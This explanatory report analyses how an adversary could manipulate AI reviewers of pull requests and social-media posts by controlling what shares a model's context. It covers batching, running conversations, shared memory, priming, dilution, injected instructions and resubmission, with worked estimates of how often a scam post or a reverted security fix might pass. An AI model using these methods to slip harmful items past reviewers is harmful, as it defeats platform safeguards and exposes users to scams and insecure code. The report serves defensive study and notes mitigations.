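# Manipulating AI review queues through submission order and context

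## How AI review queues work and where an adversary could act

An AI reviewer is a language model that gives verdicts on items other people submit, such as whether to approve a code change or remove a post. The items wait in a review queue until the model gets to them. By late 2025, about one in seven pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase, awaiting approval to be merged) involved AI review, according to an industry report cited in *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026). Social platforms automate moderation too, partly because their rules have grown beyond what people can apply consistently. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,014 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,298 in Meta's.

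A language model bases its verdict on its context, which is everything in the prompt or conversation at that moment. If the context includes other submissions, they are also inputs to the verdict, though operators of such systems usually assume that the verdict on an item depends on that item alone. Someone who can submit freely might therefore arrange the submissions around a bad item so that it passes.

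### Two borderline items

One of the two examples used throughout is a code change that removes a few lines added by an earlier security fix. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested reversals of this sort, including one in the open-source project strapi, where the deleted lines had kept users from looking up records they had no permission to see. Such a change can look like routine cleanup, since the median fix in the researchers' sample touched only five lines. It is also hard for a model to judge. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 whole files with no hint about whether they were flawed, it flagged 95.7% of those with a known flaw, but also 88% of those in which the flaw had been repaired, though some of these may have had other real defects.

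*Content moderation*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, includes the example post "It is a great time to invest in gold!" The post passes when the prompt only lists the forbidden categories by name, but it counts as a violation once the prompt defines "Specialized Advice" to include guidance on investments. Suppose the person who wrote it runs an investment scam and wants the post to stay up.

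Both are borderline items, meaning they lie so close to the reviewer's decision threshold that a small shift changes the verdict. In the examples below, each is the target item, the one whose verdict the adversary wants to change.

### Four ways to process a queue

Operators decide how to present items to the model largely based on cost. A 100-character post has perhaps twenty words, and Bluesky's policy is about 150 times as long. If an operator sends the full policy with every post, almost all of the cost comes from the policy.

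The simplest arrangement puts each item into a fresh prompt. The model gets the instructions and the gold post, then returns a verdict. In its strict form this is isolation, meaning that the context holds no other submitted item and nothing derived from one, so earlier posts cannot affect the verdict. Code review often falls short of that. In the typical set-up that Alexopoulos and colleagues describe, a temporary machine starts when someone opens a pull request and fetches a copy of the repository, and the AI agent can then search the project's files and history. These include previously merged contributions, so if someone has accepted an adversary's earlier contribution, the agent can read it when reviewing the reversed fix.

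The word "batch" can be confusing here because items submitted in a batch may still be reviewed separately. Anthropic's *Batch processing* describes a service that accepts up to 100,000 requests together at half price and handles each one independently. If each request holds one item, each item still gets a fresh prompt.

Batching here means putting several items into one prompt and asking for a verdict on each. Anthropic suggests it for moderation that need not happen in real time, but warns that larger batches may slightly lower quality. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a study of text annotation in which batches of 25 to 100 items saved more than 80% of token costs (tokens are the units of text that providers bill) and lost less than two points of accuracy. But nothing in an ordinary language model keeps the verdicts independent. By the time it writes the verdict on the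 twelfth of 25 items, it has processed the other 24 items and its first eleven verdicts. The paper gives the example of a school pupil's answer that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, graded as correct on its own, partly correct in two random batches of 25, and correct again in a third. A post can therefore affect the verdict on the gold post even if it arrives later, provided the two share a prompt.

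In a running conversation, by contrast, the model receives one item at a time and answers it before receiving the next, with all previous items and answers still in the context. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested this arrangement on code review and content moderation and says that production systems often use it to save tokens. Items can influence later verdicts but not earlier ones. If the gold post comes eleventh, the ten posts before it and their verdicts can affect its verdict, but posts submitted after it cannot.

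Lastly, separate prompts can still share information when the system stores something from one review and inserts it into another. For code, GitHub (2026) describes a reviewer whose prompt includes recent notes that AI agents saved while working on the same repository. Atlassian's *Code Reviewer already knew the rules. We gave it history* describes one that retrieves the changes and review comments of similar past pull requests. For posts, Majumdar and colleagues tried prompts that contain the most similar posts with known verdicts. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that doesn't use a language model in the final step. It retrieves the sixteen most similar precedents from a library of 40,000, and those that are similar enough vote on the label.

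With shared memory, an earlier item can affect a later verdict only if the system stores something about that item, retrieves the record when it reviews the target, and lets the record influence the verdict. Defenses can stop an outsider at any of these steps. At GitHub, only actions by contributors with write permission can create a memory, and the agent must check the code that a memory cites before relying on it. CodeRabbit, another code review product, can turn a preference stated in a comment on any pull request or issue into a rule for future reviews, so its exposure to outsiders depends largely on whose comments it accepts.

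Even an earlier score may be enough to influence a later review. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score fixed texts from 0 to 5, with or without a note saying that the text was a revision and giving its previous score. They drew that score at random from below the pass mark. The note lowered the average score for seven of the eight models, by about 0.3 points on summaries, creative writing and factual answers but by only 0.05 on code review. This is evidence that a stored verdict can bias a separate call. However, the old score supposedly belonged to an earlier version of the same text, so the result doesn't show whether a verdict on a neighbouring submission would have the same effect.

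### What the adversary controls

The adversary is an outsider with ordinary access. They can submit many items, write them as they please and choose when to send them. They cannot change the model, its instructions or the scheduler, which is the software that decides which items share a context and in what order. They can often infer the verdicts, for example by checking whether a post has been removed. If the review set-up is public, they may also be able to practise on a private copy. Alexopoulos and colleagues did this when studying misleading descriptions of code changes, although that attack uses only the target item's own text and doesn't require other items in the context.

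How useful these powers are depends on the scheduler. If it fills batches of 25 in order of arrival, 24 well-timed posts could fill the rest of the gold post's batch. On a busy platform, the timing would have to be very precise. Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts between March and December 2025, which is more than forty a second. A batch of 25 drawn from the whole stream would span little more than half a second, and other people's posts would land in between. If the scheduler assigns posts to batches at random, timing has no effect and only volume matters. An adversary who supplies a tenth of the queue would then supply, on average, 2.4 of the target's 24 neighbours. A repository that receives a few pull requests a day is far easier to dominate, but its operator has less reason to batch because the review starts whenever somebody opens a request.

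### Four things a flood could do

Extra submissions could help the adversary in several ways, and they call for different defences.

An adversary could prime the reviewer, using the content of the surrounding items or the verdicts on them to shift the standard the model applies to the target. This could happen through assimilation, where a run of approvals makes another approval more likely, or through contrast, where a run of bad items makes the next one look better.

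An adversary could dilute the target by surrounding it with many harmless posts, which makes the model more likely to miss it. Xie and Alanwar cite a 2024 study by Matter and colleagues in which GPT-4 labelled violent speech less often as the batches grew.

Submitted items could carry injected instructions, which are text written as commands to the model. Yue and Yao found in 2025 that such text can corrupt the answers to other items in a shared prompt, and Xie and Alanwar also cite this work.

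An adversary could also overload the system by using up its computing budget or its human reviewers' time. This could work even if the system judges each post separately. For instance, Lu and colleagues send every post without a close enough precedent to a human, so a stream of unusual posts would fill the human queue.

From here on, this report covers priming and dilution. They are harder to filter item by item because each submission can be unobjectionable and contain no command. The exception is contrast priming, which requires visibly bad items that the reviewer will reject and that may lose the adversary their accounts. An experimenter can isolate priming by varying the content of neighbouring items while keeping their number fixed, and can mostly isolate dilution by varying the number while keeping the kind of content fixed. Studies that add many harmless items and change both at once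 can't show which effect caused the result.

Harmless posts already far outnumber unsafe ones in ordinary traffic. Annotators in the study by Majumdar and colleagues judged 2.7% of 1,000 random Bluesky posts unsafe. At that rate, a target post batched with 24 random posts has no unsafe post among them about half the time. As long as the batch size stays fixed, adding harmless posts to such a queue hardly changes the mix of posts around the target. Adding them would have more effect in a queue that holds only suspicious material. Among posts that Bluesky had not moderated but that closely resembled moderated ones, the annotators judged 34.6% unsafe.

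### Why borderline items matter most

The model gives a yes-or-no verdict, but it behaves as if it were comparing a score with a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off for removal is 0.50, the gold post scores 0.52 and a death threat scores 0.98. If neighbouring posts lower every score by 0.03, the model still removes the threat but no longer removes the gold post.

The measurements broadly fit this picture. Xie and Alanwar found that assigning the same items to new random batches changed 11–22% of decisions on harmful comments and short-answer grading, where the right answer is often debatable. It changed only 2.9–3.9% of decisions on whether a review was favourable, which was easy for the models. Temkit tested running conversations and found that the history had about twice as much effect on items the model had answered inconsistently without it as on items the model had always answered the same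 way.

A model's confidence only partly protects an item from manipulation. In Xie and Alanwar's tests, items that models graded confidently on their own still received different grades in 6–21% of cases on the two harder tasks. An adversary would also have to test items to find promising targets, because an item that looks borderline to a person may not be borderline for the model. In 79% of the cases Temkit had labelled ambiguous, the model gave the same answer every time.

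Lu and colleagues note that even without an attack, a model may judge identical content differently under an identical prompt, especially in borderline cases. A scammer who can repost the gold post until it passes may not need to arrange a queue. A change in verdicts is evidence of manipulation only if it exceeds the variation that repetition alone would produce.

### What a successful attack has to achieve

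An adversary needs the shift to go in a particular direction, which is hard to predict. Temkit lists five dismissive or inflammatory comments that GPT-4.1 Nano rejected ten times out of ten when each stood alone, but approved ten times out of ten after ten turns that consisted mostly of rejections. An adversary who expected earlier rejections to lead to more would have got the opposite result. The paper's text describes a general drift towards "no", but under its own scoring formula, the average figures mean that verdicts moved towards "yes" after mostly negative, evenly mixed and mostly positive histories. The probabilities that Temkit measured directly, for two models on code review, also moved towards "yes" after both of the one-sided histories tested. If the formula is right, earlier items made the reviewers more lenient regardless of the verdicts on those items, which is the direction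 most adversaries would want.

An adversary also needs the shift to affect the item they chose. When 11–22% of decisions change between random batches, some items gain and others lose, without anyone choosing which. That figure measures how unstable a reviewer is, but a scammer can't use it to predict whether the gold post will pass tomorrow. If the platform closes the scammer's account after one removal, the scammer also gets few attempts.

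Finally, the manipulation has to work in the system as deployed, where the model's verdict may not be final. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline (2026)* describes models settling the easy cases quickly while human experts decide the hard ones with access to the model's reasons. Anthropic likewise suggests that an operator might block high-risk messages automatically and flag users with many medium-risk ones for human review. For the reversed security fix, the AI reviewer's approval may be only a recommendation to the maintainer who decides on the merge. Human review protects the items that are easiest to shift, but only if the system recognises them as hard, which it may not. In the example from Xie and Alanwar, a rule that sends uncertain cases to a human would not have sent the pupil's answer either time, because the model gave it the correct grade with a probability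 of 0.97 when it was graded alone and the wrong grade with a probability that rounds to 1.00 in one of the batches.

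## Why earlier items can change a verdict

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, computing the probabilities for each token from all the text so far, including what it has already written. In the batches of 25 texts that Xie and Alanwar tested, each verdict is a single digit, and the model writes each digit with all 25 texts and its earlier digits as input.

In symbols, let x be the texts of all the items and yₜ the verdict for the item in slot t, counting from zero. The probability of a full set of 25 verdicts is a product with one factor per slot:

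p(y | x) = p(y₀ | x) · p(y₁ | x, y₀) · p(y₂ | x, y₀, y₁) · … · p(y₂₄ | x, y₀, …, y₂₃)

The vertical bar means "given". Each factor depends on all of x and on every earlier verdict. If the model judged each item separately, the factor for slot t would shrink to p(yₜ | xₜ), where xₜ is that item's own text. Telling the model to judge items separately is not enough. In their prompt for marking school answers, Xie and Alanwar wrote that each answer "is graded on its own", but the verdicts still depended on the batch.

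Xie and Alanwar use "text channel" for the influence of the other items' texts and "verdict channel" for the influence of the verdicts already written. They found that editing either one while holding the other fixed changed verdicts. If the gold post is in slot 12, all 24 neighbours can influence its verdict through the text channel, but only the twelve before it can do so through the verdict channel. An outsider can write texts but not verdicts, so they can use the verdict channel only by submitting items whose verdicts they can predict.

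### Separable graders

Xie and Alanwar call a grader separable if it gives an item the same verdict in every context. They describe an item's context by its slot, its membership (which other items share the prompt) and the order of those items. If Yᵢ(c) is the level the model assigns to item i in context c, separability means that Yᵢ(c) = Yᵢ(c′) for every item i and every pair of contexts c and c′. This resembles the assumption of no interference in causal inference, where treating one patient must not affect another patient's outcome, but it also rules out any effect of the item's own slot.

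The scammer behind the gold post cares only about the yes-or-no decision, which can be independent of the rest of the batch even if the level is not. For example, a review might get four stars in one batch and five in another, but if the operator only asks whether it has at least four, the decision is the same.

Suppose a random batch leads to removal of item i with probability pᵢ. Two independently drawn batches then lead to different verdicts on the item with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is zero only if pᵢ is 0 or 1. Any difference beyond numerical noise therefore shows that the decisions are not separable, meaning that the verdict on an item depends on the rest of its batch. It doesn't show which neighbours help the target, for which there are at least three explanations.

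### Imitation, comparison and expected shares

Language models can learn a task from a few solved examples in the prompt, which is called few-shot learning. The same ability could lead a model to treat its own past verdicts as examples and continue the pattern, which is called assimilation. In an early study, *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues gave a small version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and asked it to classify more. The model favoured whichever label was more common among the examples, and it favoured the most recent label even more. After three positive examples followed by one negative, it called nearly 90% of the test reviews negative.

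The experimenters in that study supplied the labels for the examples, and the models are long out of date. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) reports that agents working through a task over many turns also copied their own previous responses as if they were examples. The preference for the latest label may be less likely to persist in newer models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the position of information in the prompt had almost no effect on performance when models reasoned at length before answering, though it didn't test the position of earlier verdicts.

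A reviewer might instead judge each item by comparison with the others, which produces contrast. Xie and Alanwar cite Allen Parducci's 1965 range-frequency model, a theory of how people assign things to categories. In that model, a rating is a compromise between where the item falls in the range of items seen and how it ranks among them. Suppose the gold post has a harmfulness of 30 on some internal scale and its neighbours run from 0 to 40, which puts it 75% of the way up the range. If a death threat at 95 is added, the gold post is only 32% of the way up. A single extreme item can stretch the range like this, but it takes many worse posts to move the gold post far down the ranking.

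Current models make some use of comparison. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 to rate how it would feel to win or lose amounts between £0.20 and £12. The models rated the amounts in separate prompts, then one at a time with their earlier ratings in view, then all together. In separate prompts, ratings grew roughly as the amount raised to a power of 0.16 to 0.20, so a £12 win scored little more than twice as high as a 20p win. The power was 0.34 to 0.56 with earlier ratings in view, and 0.87 to 0.98, which is close to proportional, with all the amounts in one prompt. The joint prompt also asked for a numbered list instead of a single number, which may explain part of the change. The study didn't vary which other amounts were in view, so it shows that seeing other amounts changes how models use a scale, but not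 that a mediocre item is rated higher when it appears beside a bad one.

The remaining explanation is that a reviewer's running tally of verdicts affects the next one. In *Daily Horizons*, Simonsohn and Gino (2013) proposed that an interviewer who expects to rate about half of all applicants positively will be reluctant to rate nearly everyone positively in one day. A fourth good applicant in a row would then get a lower rating because of the previous three verdicts, even if the interviewer doesn't compare the applicants. They supported this with records of business school interviews, which Simonsohn received through Gino. On Many Co-Authors (2023), a site where Gino's co-authors report where the data in their joint papers came from, Simonsohn wrote that he believes these data were not tampered with.

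Models trained on human text might do something similar. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) reports that GPT-4 and Gemma switched between heads and tails too often when generating sequences of coin flips, as people do, but to a greater degree. Generating coin flips is very different from reviewing posts, but screening papers is more similar. In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B decide which papers belonged in five literature reviews, either one paper at a time or in random batches of 20. Batching raised the share of papers the model included by 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points in the four reviews where under a fifth of the papers belonged, but lowered it by 25.3 points in the review where 53% belonged. With GPT-5 mini, batching also lowered the share in that last review, by 11 points, but did not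 consistently raise or lower it in the other four.

Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may drift towards an intermediate share of inclusions, though they say they can't identify the mechanism. The same pattern would appear if the model compared papers with each other, because a half-relevant paper stands out among 19 irrelevant ones but looks weak among ten good ones. If the model does drift towards a share, the operator can't easily set it, since a sentence stating the true share changed none of Llama's 6,642 batched decisions.

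The accounts give an adversary conflicting advice about what to submit before the gold post:

| Account | After a run of harmless posts that the model approved | After a run of bad posts that the model removed |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Approval likelier | Removal likelier |
| Comparison | Removal likelier | Approval likelier |
| Expected share | Removal likelier, if approvals exceed the expected share | Approval likelier, if removals exceed the expected share |

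The conditions in the last row matter for moderation. If a reviewer expected 2.7% of posts to be unsafe, as in ordinary Bluesky traffic, 24 approvals in a row would be unremarkable and would create no pressure to remove the next post. A few removals in a row would be far more than the reviewer expected.

An experimenter can distinguish these explanations by keeping the earlier texts fixed and changing only their verdicts. Imitation would move the new verdict toward the earlier ones, expected shares would move it away from them, and pure comparison would leave it unchanged. When the verdicts haven't been altered, all three influences may operate at once and partly cancel, so a small average effect doesn't mean that each influence is small.

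### The threshold model and its square-root law

Whatever moves the scores, Xie and Alanwar use a simple model to work out how many decisions change as a result. As before, the reviewer removes an item if its score is above a cut-off, here called h. The score is the item's own average over all contexts plus a deviation due to the present one. Across items and contexts, scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. D is the share of the variance that comes from the context, so an item's scores in two independent contexts have a correlation of 1 − D. The share of decisions that differ between the two contexts is then

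F = (1/π) ∫ e^(−h²/(1+r)) / √(1 − r²) dr, with r running from 1 − D to 1.

If the cut-off is at the median, so that the reviewer removes half of all items, h is 0 and the formula reduces to F = arccos(1 − D)/π. For small D this is about √(2D)/π, so F grows roughly with the square root of D, and even a tiny share of the variance has a visible effect. A context that accounts for 1% of the variance flips 4.5% of decisions, and one that accounts for 10% flips 14.4%.

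The square root appears because an item flips when the cut-off falls between its two scores. At D = 0.01, an item's two scores differ by 0.11 standard deviations on average, and a band of that width around the median contains about 4.5% of items. The gap, and therefore the band, widens with the standard deviation of the context's effect, which is the square root of its variance.

This is why ordinary accuracy checks can miss the problem. In the same framework, when D is small, the scores get worse at ranking harmful items above harmless ones by an amount proportional to D. At D = 0.01 that loss is tiny, but about one decision in 22 changes. The law also limits how much averaging helps, since averaging an item's score over four independent contexts cuts the variance to a quarter but only halves the flips.

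In most moderation queues, the reviewer removes fewer than half of the posts. If the cut-off is so high that the reviewer removes only 2.7% of them, a context share of 1% flips about 0.7% of all decisions. In half of those flips, the reviewer removes a post in the first batch but lets it through in the second. These posts make up about 13% of everything removed in the first batch, compared with 4.5% when the cut-off is at the median. The percentage is higher when violations are rare because a larger share of the removed posts lies just above the cut-off.

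The model makes the simplifying assumption that context moves every item by the same typical amount. For most of the flip patterns that Xie and Alanwar had not fitted it to, its predictions were within about one percentage point. Over fifteen batches, however, the share of items that changed verdict at least once was 1.8 percentage points higher than predicted, which they read as a sign that context affects some items more than others. Rarer words may be one reason. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), most of the models tested as safety judges kept most of their verdicts when given extra context, and the verdicts that changed tended to be on texts with rarer words, about which the models presumably had less information. Context might therefore change the verdict on a scam in unfamiliar slang more easily than on one in plain English with the same score.

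### Random variation and a directed push

D describes how verdicts vary when a batch is filled at random, with about as many flips towards removal as towards approval. An adversary wants to choose the other items in the batch so that scores move towards approval.

Suppose earlier items lower every score by 0.1 standard deviations, and the reviewer removes items that score above a cut-off set at the original median. If the scores follow a normal curve, 4.0% of all items were less than 0.1 standard deviations above the cut-off, and these go from removal to approval. They make up 8% of the items that the reviewer would otherwise have removed, so an adversary who picked one of those items at random would get it approved about one time in twelve.

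Whether earlier items change the verdict on a particular item depends on its margin, the distance between its score and the cut-off. If the gold post scores 0.06 above the cut-off, the push from earlier items is enough to get it approved. If the reversed security fix scores 0.3 above, the reviewer still rejects it, and sending more items helps only if they make the push larger.

As a reasonable first approximation, earlier items push all later verdicts in the same direction, at least in the old models where researchers have looked for this effect. Zhao and colleagues found that the biases in GPT-3 typically shifted its output probabilities in a simple way. With one prompt, the model labelled far too many reviews positive at the usual cut-off of 0.50, but a cut-off of 0.68 would have made it right 94% of the time. When they replaced the review with "N/A", which has no sentiment, GPT-3 still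 gave it a 61.8% probability of being positive after one negative and one positive example. Part of that bias came from the examples and part from the model's general preference for some words.

In practice, the scatter remains when an adversary adds a push. Suppose again that D = 0.01, so the context moves a score by 0.1 standard deviations in a typical batch, and that the gold post has a margin of 0.128. The post passes 10% of the time in a random batch and 39% of the time with a push of 0.1. An adversary who gets only one attempt would still expect to fail.

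### Why unstable verdicts reward resubmission

Suppose the scammer keeps reposting the gold post, and each attempt independently has a 10% chance of approval. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The author of a harmless post gains nothing comparable from this instability, because the post needs to pass only once and may fail by bad luck. When reposting is easy, a push mainly reduces the number of attempts needed. At 10% per attempt, the scammer needs seven attempts for a better than even chance of approval, and at 39% they need two.

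The 65% figure assumes that this particular post has a 10% chance every time, which an average of 10% across many posts doesn't imply. If one post in ten always passes and the other nine never do, the average is also 10%, but resubmitting a post never changes its result. The threshold model lies between these cases. With the cut-off at the median and D = 0.10, an item that one batch removed has a 14.4% chance of passing in a fresh random batch. Over ten further attempts, the model gives only about a 40% chance of at least one approval, because many of the removed items are well above the cut-off and keep failing. Treating the attempts as independent draws at 14.4% would give 79%.

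Repeating an attempt also helps only if something changes between attempts. In a batch, the neighbours change each time. If the items are reviewed in isolation and the model always chooses the most likely token, reposting the same text should return the same verdict apart from numerical noise. In Xie and Alanwar's batches, that noise changed 0.5–2.1% of decisions on harmful comments and school answers. Some systems choose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, which adds variation, but perhaps not much. When Temkit ran a pilot with such sampling and no conversation history, repeated verdicts on an item agreed with the majority verdict 95.9% of the time. To get a different verdict from an isolated reviewer, a scammer would probably have to reword the post, and each rewording is a new item with its own margin.

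Earlier attempts can also affect later ones. In a running conversation, the rejected copy and its verdict may still be in the context when the next copy arrives, and the model's tendency to imitate earlier verdicts would count against the new copy. A shared memory might record the rejection, which could pull the next verdict down, as earlier scores did in the anchoring experiments by Kapetanovic and colleagues. On a code repository, a maintainer can see that someone has submitted the same change before. An operator can deliberately link attempts by matching reposted text to the original and reusing the first verdict, so that the model judges each wording only once.

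## What studies of human reviewers show

Researchers measured how earlier items affect human reviewers long before language models reviewed anything. The term "threshold priming" comes from one of these studies. If models have learned human habits of judgement, the results suggest in which direction earlier items might shift the models' verdicts.

### Threshold priming in relevance judgements

To compare search engines, researchers pay assessors to judge how relevant each document is to a topic. In *The Effect of Threshold Priming and Need for Cognition on Relevance Calibration and Assessment* (2013), Scholer, Kelly and colleagues tested whether the first documents an assessor sees change the standard they apply to the rest. The experiment used three topics with 48 documents each and a four-point scale, and 82 people completed it. The first 20 documents were of high, medium or low relevance,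 depending on the group, and the other 28 were the same for everyone. People who started with low-relevance documents gave the shared documents significantly higher average scores than the other two groups did.

This is a contrast effect, and it would help a scammer who could put twenty terrible posts in front of the gold post. But although the averages shifted, individual grades were noisy. When participants unknowingly rated a few documents a second time, they gave the same grade only about 52% of the time. The effect may also wear off. *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (Sakai, Tao and Zeng, 2022) reports Scholer and colleagues' conclusion that people recalibrate as they see more varied documents.

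Sakai and colleagues review other experiments on document order, which have had mixed results. In 1988, Eisenberg and Barry asked assessors to rate 15 descriptions on a seven-point scale. The assessors avoided extreme scores early on, perhaps to save them for later. Avoiding extremes requires a scale with many grades, so this effect might not apply to a yes-or-no verdict. In 2004, Huang and Wang varied the number of documents and found order effects for lists of 15 to 60, but none for 5 or 75. They suspected that 75 documents left people too tired to judge carefully.

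Sakai and colleagues ran a much larger test, with eight judgements on each of 32,375 pairs of topic and document. Half of the judgements came from lists that put the documents most likely to be relevant first, and half from lists in random order. The order made no practical difference to how well assessors agreed, but those who saw the most likely documents first rated documents that many search engines had ranked highly more favourably. The resulting rankings of search engines could differ considerably from those based on random order. Contrast could explain this, because the weaker documents came after the strong ones, but so could a preference for whatever comes first.

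Standards also drift when nobody is manipulating the order. Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin (2010), in *Relatively Relevant*, looked for pairs of nearly identical documents that the same assessor had judged. In one collection of web pages, pairs with matching judgements were 207 places apart in the list on average, and pairs with conflicting judgements were 455 apart. Careless slips would have produced equal distances. The drift mostly concerned borderline documents. Pairs judged "not relevant" and "partially relevant" were 510 places apart on average, while pairs judged "not relevant" and "highly relevant" were only 221 apart, hardly more than matching pairs.

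### Successive decisions by judges, loan officers and umpires

*Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) provides the best evidence from real work. It found that in three professions, a positive decision makes the next decision less likely to be positive.

| Reviewers | Change in the chance of a "yes" after a previous "yes" | Where the effect was larger |
|---|---|---|
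| US asylum judges, 150,357 decisions | −0.5 percentage points | −3.3 points when judges without extreme grant rates heard two cases of the same type on one day |
| Indian loan officers in an experiment | −8 points when pay didn't depend on accuracy | −23 points among officers with moderate approval rates |
| Baseball umpires, about 1.5 million calls | −0.9 points | Ten to fifteen times as large for pitches near the edge of the strike zone as for obvious ones |

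The effect is unlikely to come from strong and weak cases happening to alternate. Asylum courts assign cases to judges at random, and judges take them in order of arrival. A wave of similar refugees from a war would make neighbouring cases more alike, which would hide the effect instead of creating it. Chen and colleagues also controlled for how often other judges in the same court had recently granted asylum. For umpires, a tracking system recorded where each pitch crossed the plate, so the researchers could compare calls on pitches in the same place.

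In the loan experiment, the order of the files was random, but most sessions contained exactly four good loans out of six, so after a good loan the next one was slightly more likely to be bad. An officer who noticed this would have been right to alternate. Chen and colleagues think that few noticed, because the experimenters had told the officers that the files were a random draw from a large pool. Officers who earned more for accuracy had more reason to exploit the pattern, yet they alternated less.

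The authors favor the gambler's fallacy as an explanation, which is the belief that streaks occur by chance less often than they do. Under this explanation, a judge who has just granted asylum expects the next case to be weaker before opening the file. Under a contrast effect, the judge would compare the two cases after seeing both. In the asylum and loan data, the previous decision predicted the next one, and finer measures of the previous case's quality did not improve the prediction. In the terms used earlier for language models, the influence seems to have run through the verdict channel and not the text channel. The authors don't rule out contrast, since they may have measured quality poorly.

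Their results fit less well with the running tally that Simonsohn and Gino proposed for interviewers. Compared with two denials in a row, a denial followed by a grant lowered the chance of a grant in the next case by 3.7 percentage points. A grant followed by a denial made no significant difference, although the tally is the same. Two grants in a row lowered the chance by 5.5 points, which was not significantly more than 3.7. If moderators behave like these judges, the scammer mainly needs the moderator to remove the post immediately before the gold post, and sending a long run of bad posts would add little.

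The effect on any one case is small. If the strength of cases follows a normal curve, a difference of 3.3 percentage points at the grant rates in this sample corresponds to moving the cut-off by a little under a tenth of a standard deviation. The authors estimate that the effect reversed about 1.6% of decisions in the group of asylum cases where it was strongest.

### When bad items become rare

An adversary who floods a queue with harmless items makes bad items a smaller share of what the reviewer sees. Psychologists have studied this change directly, and two lines of research reached opposite conclusions.

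Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that people widen a category when its members become rare. As blue dots became scarce, participants started to call purple dots blue. When threatening faces became scarce, they judged neutral faces threatening, and when unethical requests became scarce, they judged innocuous requests unethical. This happened even when the experimenters warned participants about the effect and paid them to resist it. A moderator who reacted this way to many harmless posts would become stricter and be more likely to remove the gold post.

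The older finding is that people miss more targets when targets are rare, called the low-prevalence effect. In *Hacking the Human* (2018), Sawyer and Hancock tested it as a possible form of cyberattack. Their participants handled 300 emails in a simulated office job, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, professional security staff also failed to detect fake IDs when these were rare. In *You shall not pass*, people comparing faces with ID photos missed more mismatches when mismatches were rare, and were comparatively confident when they did. If moderators react in the same way, a flood of harmless posts would help a harmful one get past them.

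Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that most evidence for the low-prevalence effect comes from visual search, in which people look for a target among other items, whereas the dots experiment was a simple classification task. People searching can miss a target by stopping too soon. Finding the reversed security fix in a large code change resembles a search, while judging the gold post is closer to classification.

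Feedback seems to matter more. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study, volunteers classified images of skin lesions. When told after each image whether they had been right, they became more reluctant to report disease if it was rare, and this reluctance carried over into the next block. Without feedback, the low-prevalence effect vanished. There was a slight difference in the direction Levari and colleagues had found, but it wasn't statistically significant, so this is at best a weak replication. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of cancerous blood cells, likewise describes feedback as able to change the direction of the effect when people don't know in advance how common the targets are.

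A plausible reason is that when almost every ID is genuine, a checker who accepts them all and gets feedback is told "correct" nearly every time, and learns that fakes are hardly worth looking for. A checker without feedback knows only their own answers, and after a long run of "genuine" may suspect they are being too lenient and start to count more doubtful IDs as fake. Feedback can also have the opposite effect. In experiments described in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a short period in which targets were common and people got feedback made them more willing to report targets, and the change lasted when targets became rare again without feedback.

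The effect of a flood on human moderators probably depends on the feedback they get on past decisions. A moderator who hears about every wrongful removal but rarely about a missed scam might become more lenient even without a flood.

A flood also has to be large to change the share of unsafe posts. If 2.7% of posts are unsafe, as in the Bluesky sample, an adversary would have to add 1.7 harmless posts for every existing one to reduce the share to 1%. Across the whole Bluesky stream, that is around 70 posts a second.

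### Experiments on code review

Two experiments with programmers looked at order and context in code review. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan and colleagues analysed 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that files shown earlier received more comments, even after accounting for differences such as the number of added lines. They then asked 106 people to review a change with two unrelated defects in different files, and swapped the positions of the files between groups. Position made no difference for one defect, but the odds of finding the other were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first. If half of the reviewers would find that defect when its file came first, about a quarter would find it when the file came last.

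Popular review tools list files alphabetically, so submitters have some influence over which file comes last. The experiment shows that people give less attention to the end of a list. Because all the files belong to the same submission, it does not show that one person's pull request affects the verdict on another's.

In *Primers or Reminders?* (2020), Spadini and colleagues tested whether an existing review comment draws attention away from other problems. They had 85 developers review code and showed some of them another reviewer's comment about a bug. The comment helped developers find another bug of the same type, but only when it was a type that reviewers don't normally consider. It had no detectable effect on whether they found other types. In this experiment, an adversary would therefore have gained nothing by planting an obvious bug as a distraction, and might have alerted reviewers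 to a similar bug elsewhere.

### What could carry over to language models

The effects of fatigue on human reviewers do not carry over to AI models, because a model applies the same weights to the five-hundredth item as to the first. If tired people overlook the last file in a list, that is no reason to expect a model to do so. Models can do worse on long prompts, but not because of fatigue. The effects of pay and professional experience also have no direct counterpart in models.

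Human reviewers also differ from models in memory. Sanderson and colleagues suspected that standards drift partly because assessors forget the documents they judged earlier. In a running conversation, those documents stay in the model's context, so its standard might drift less, or old documents might influence it for longer. A fresh prompt removes that influence, but a human judge can't clear their memory. The asylum judges' decisions still depended on the previous case when they had heard it the day before, though only about half as strongly.

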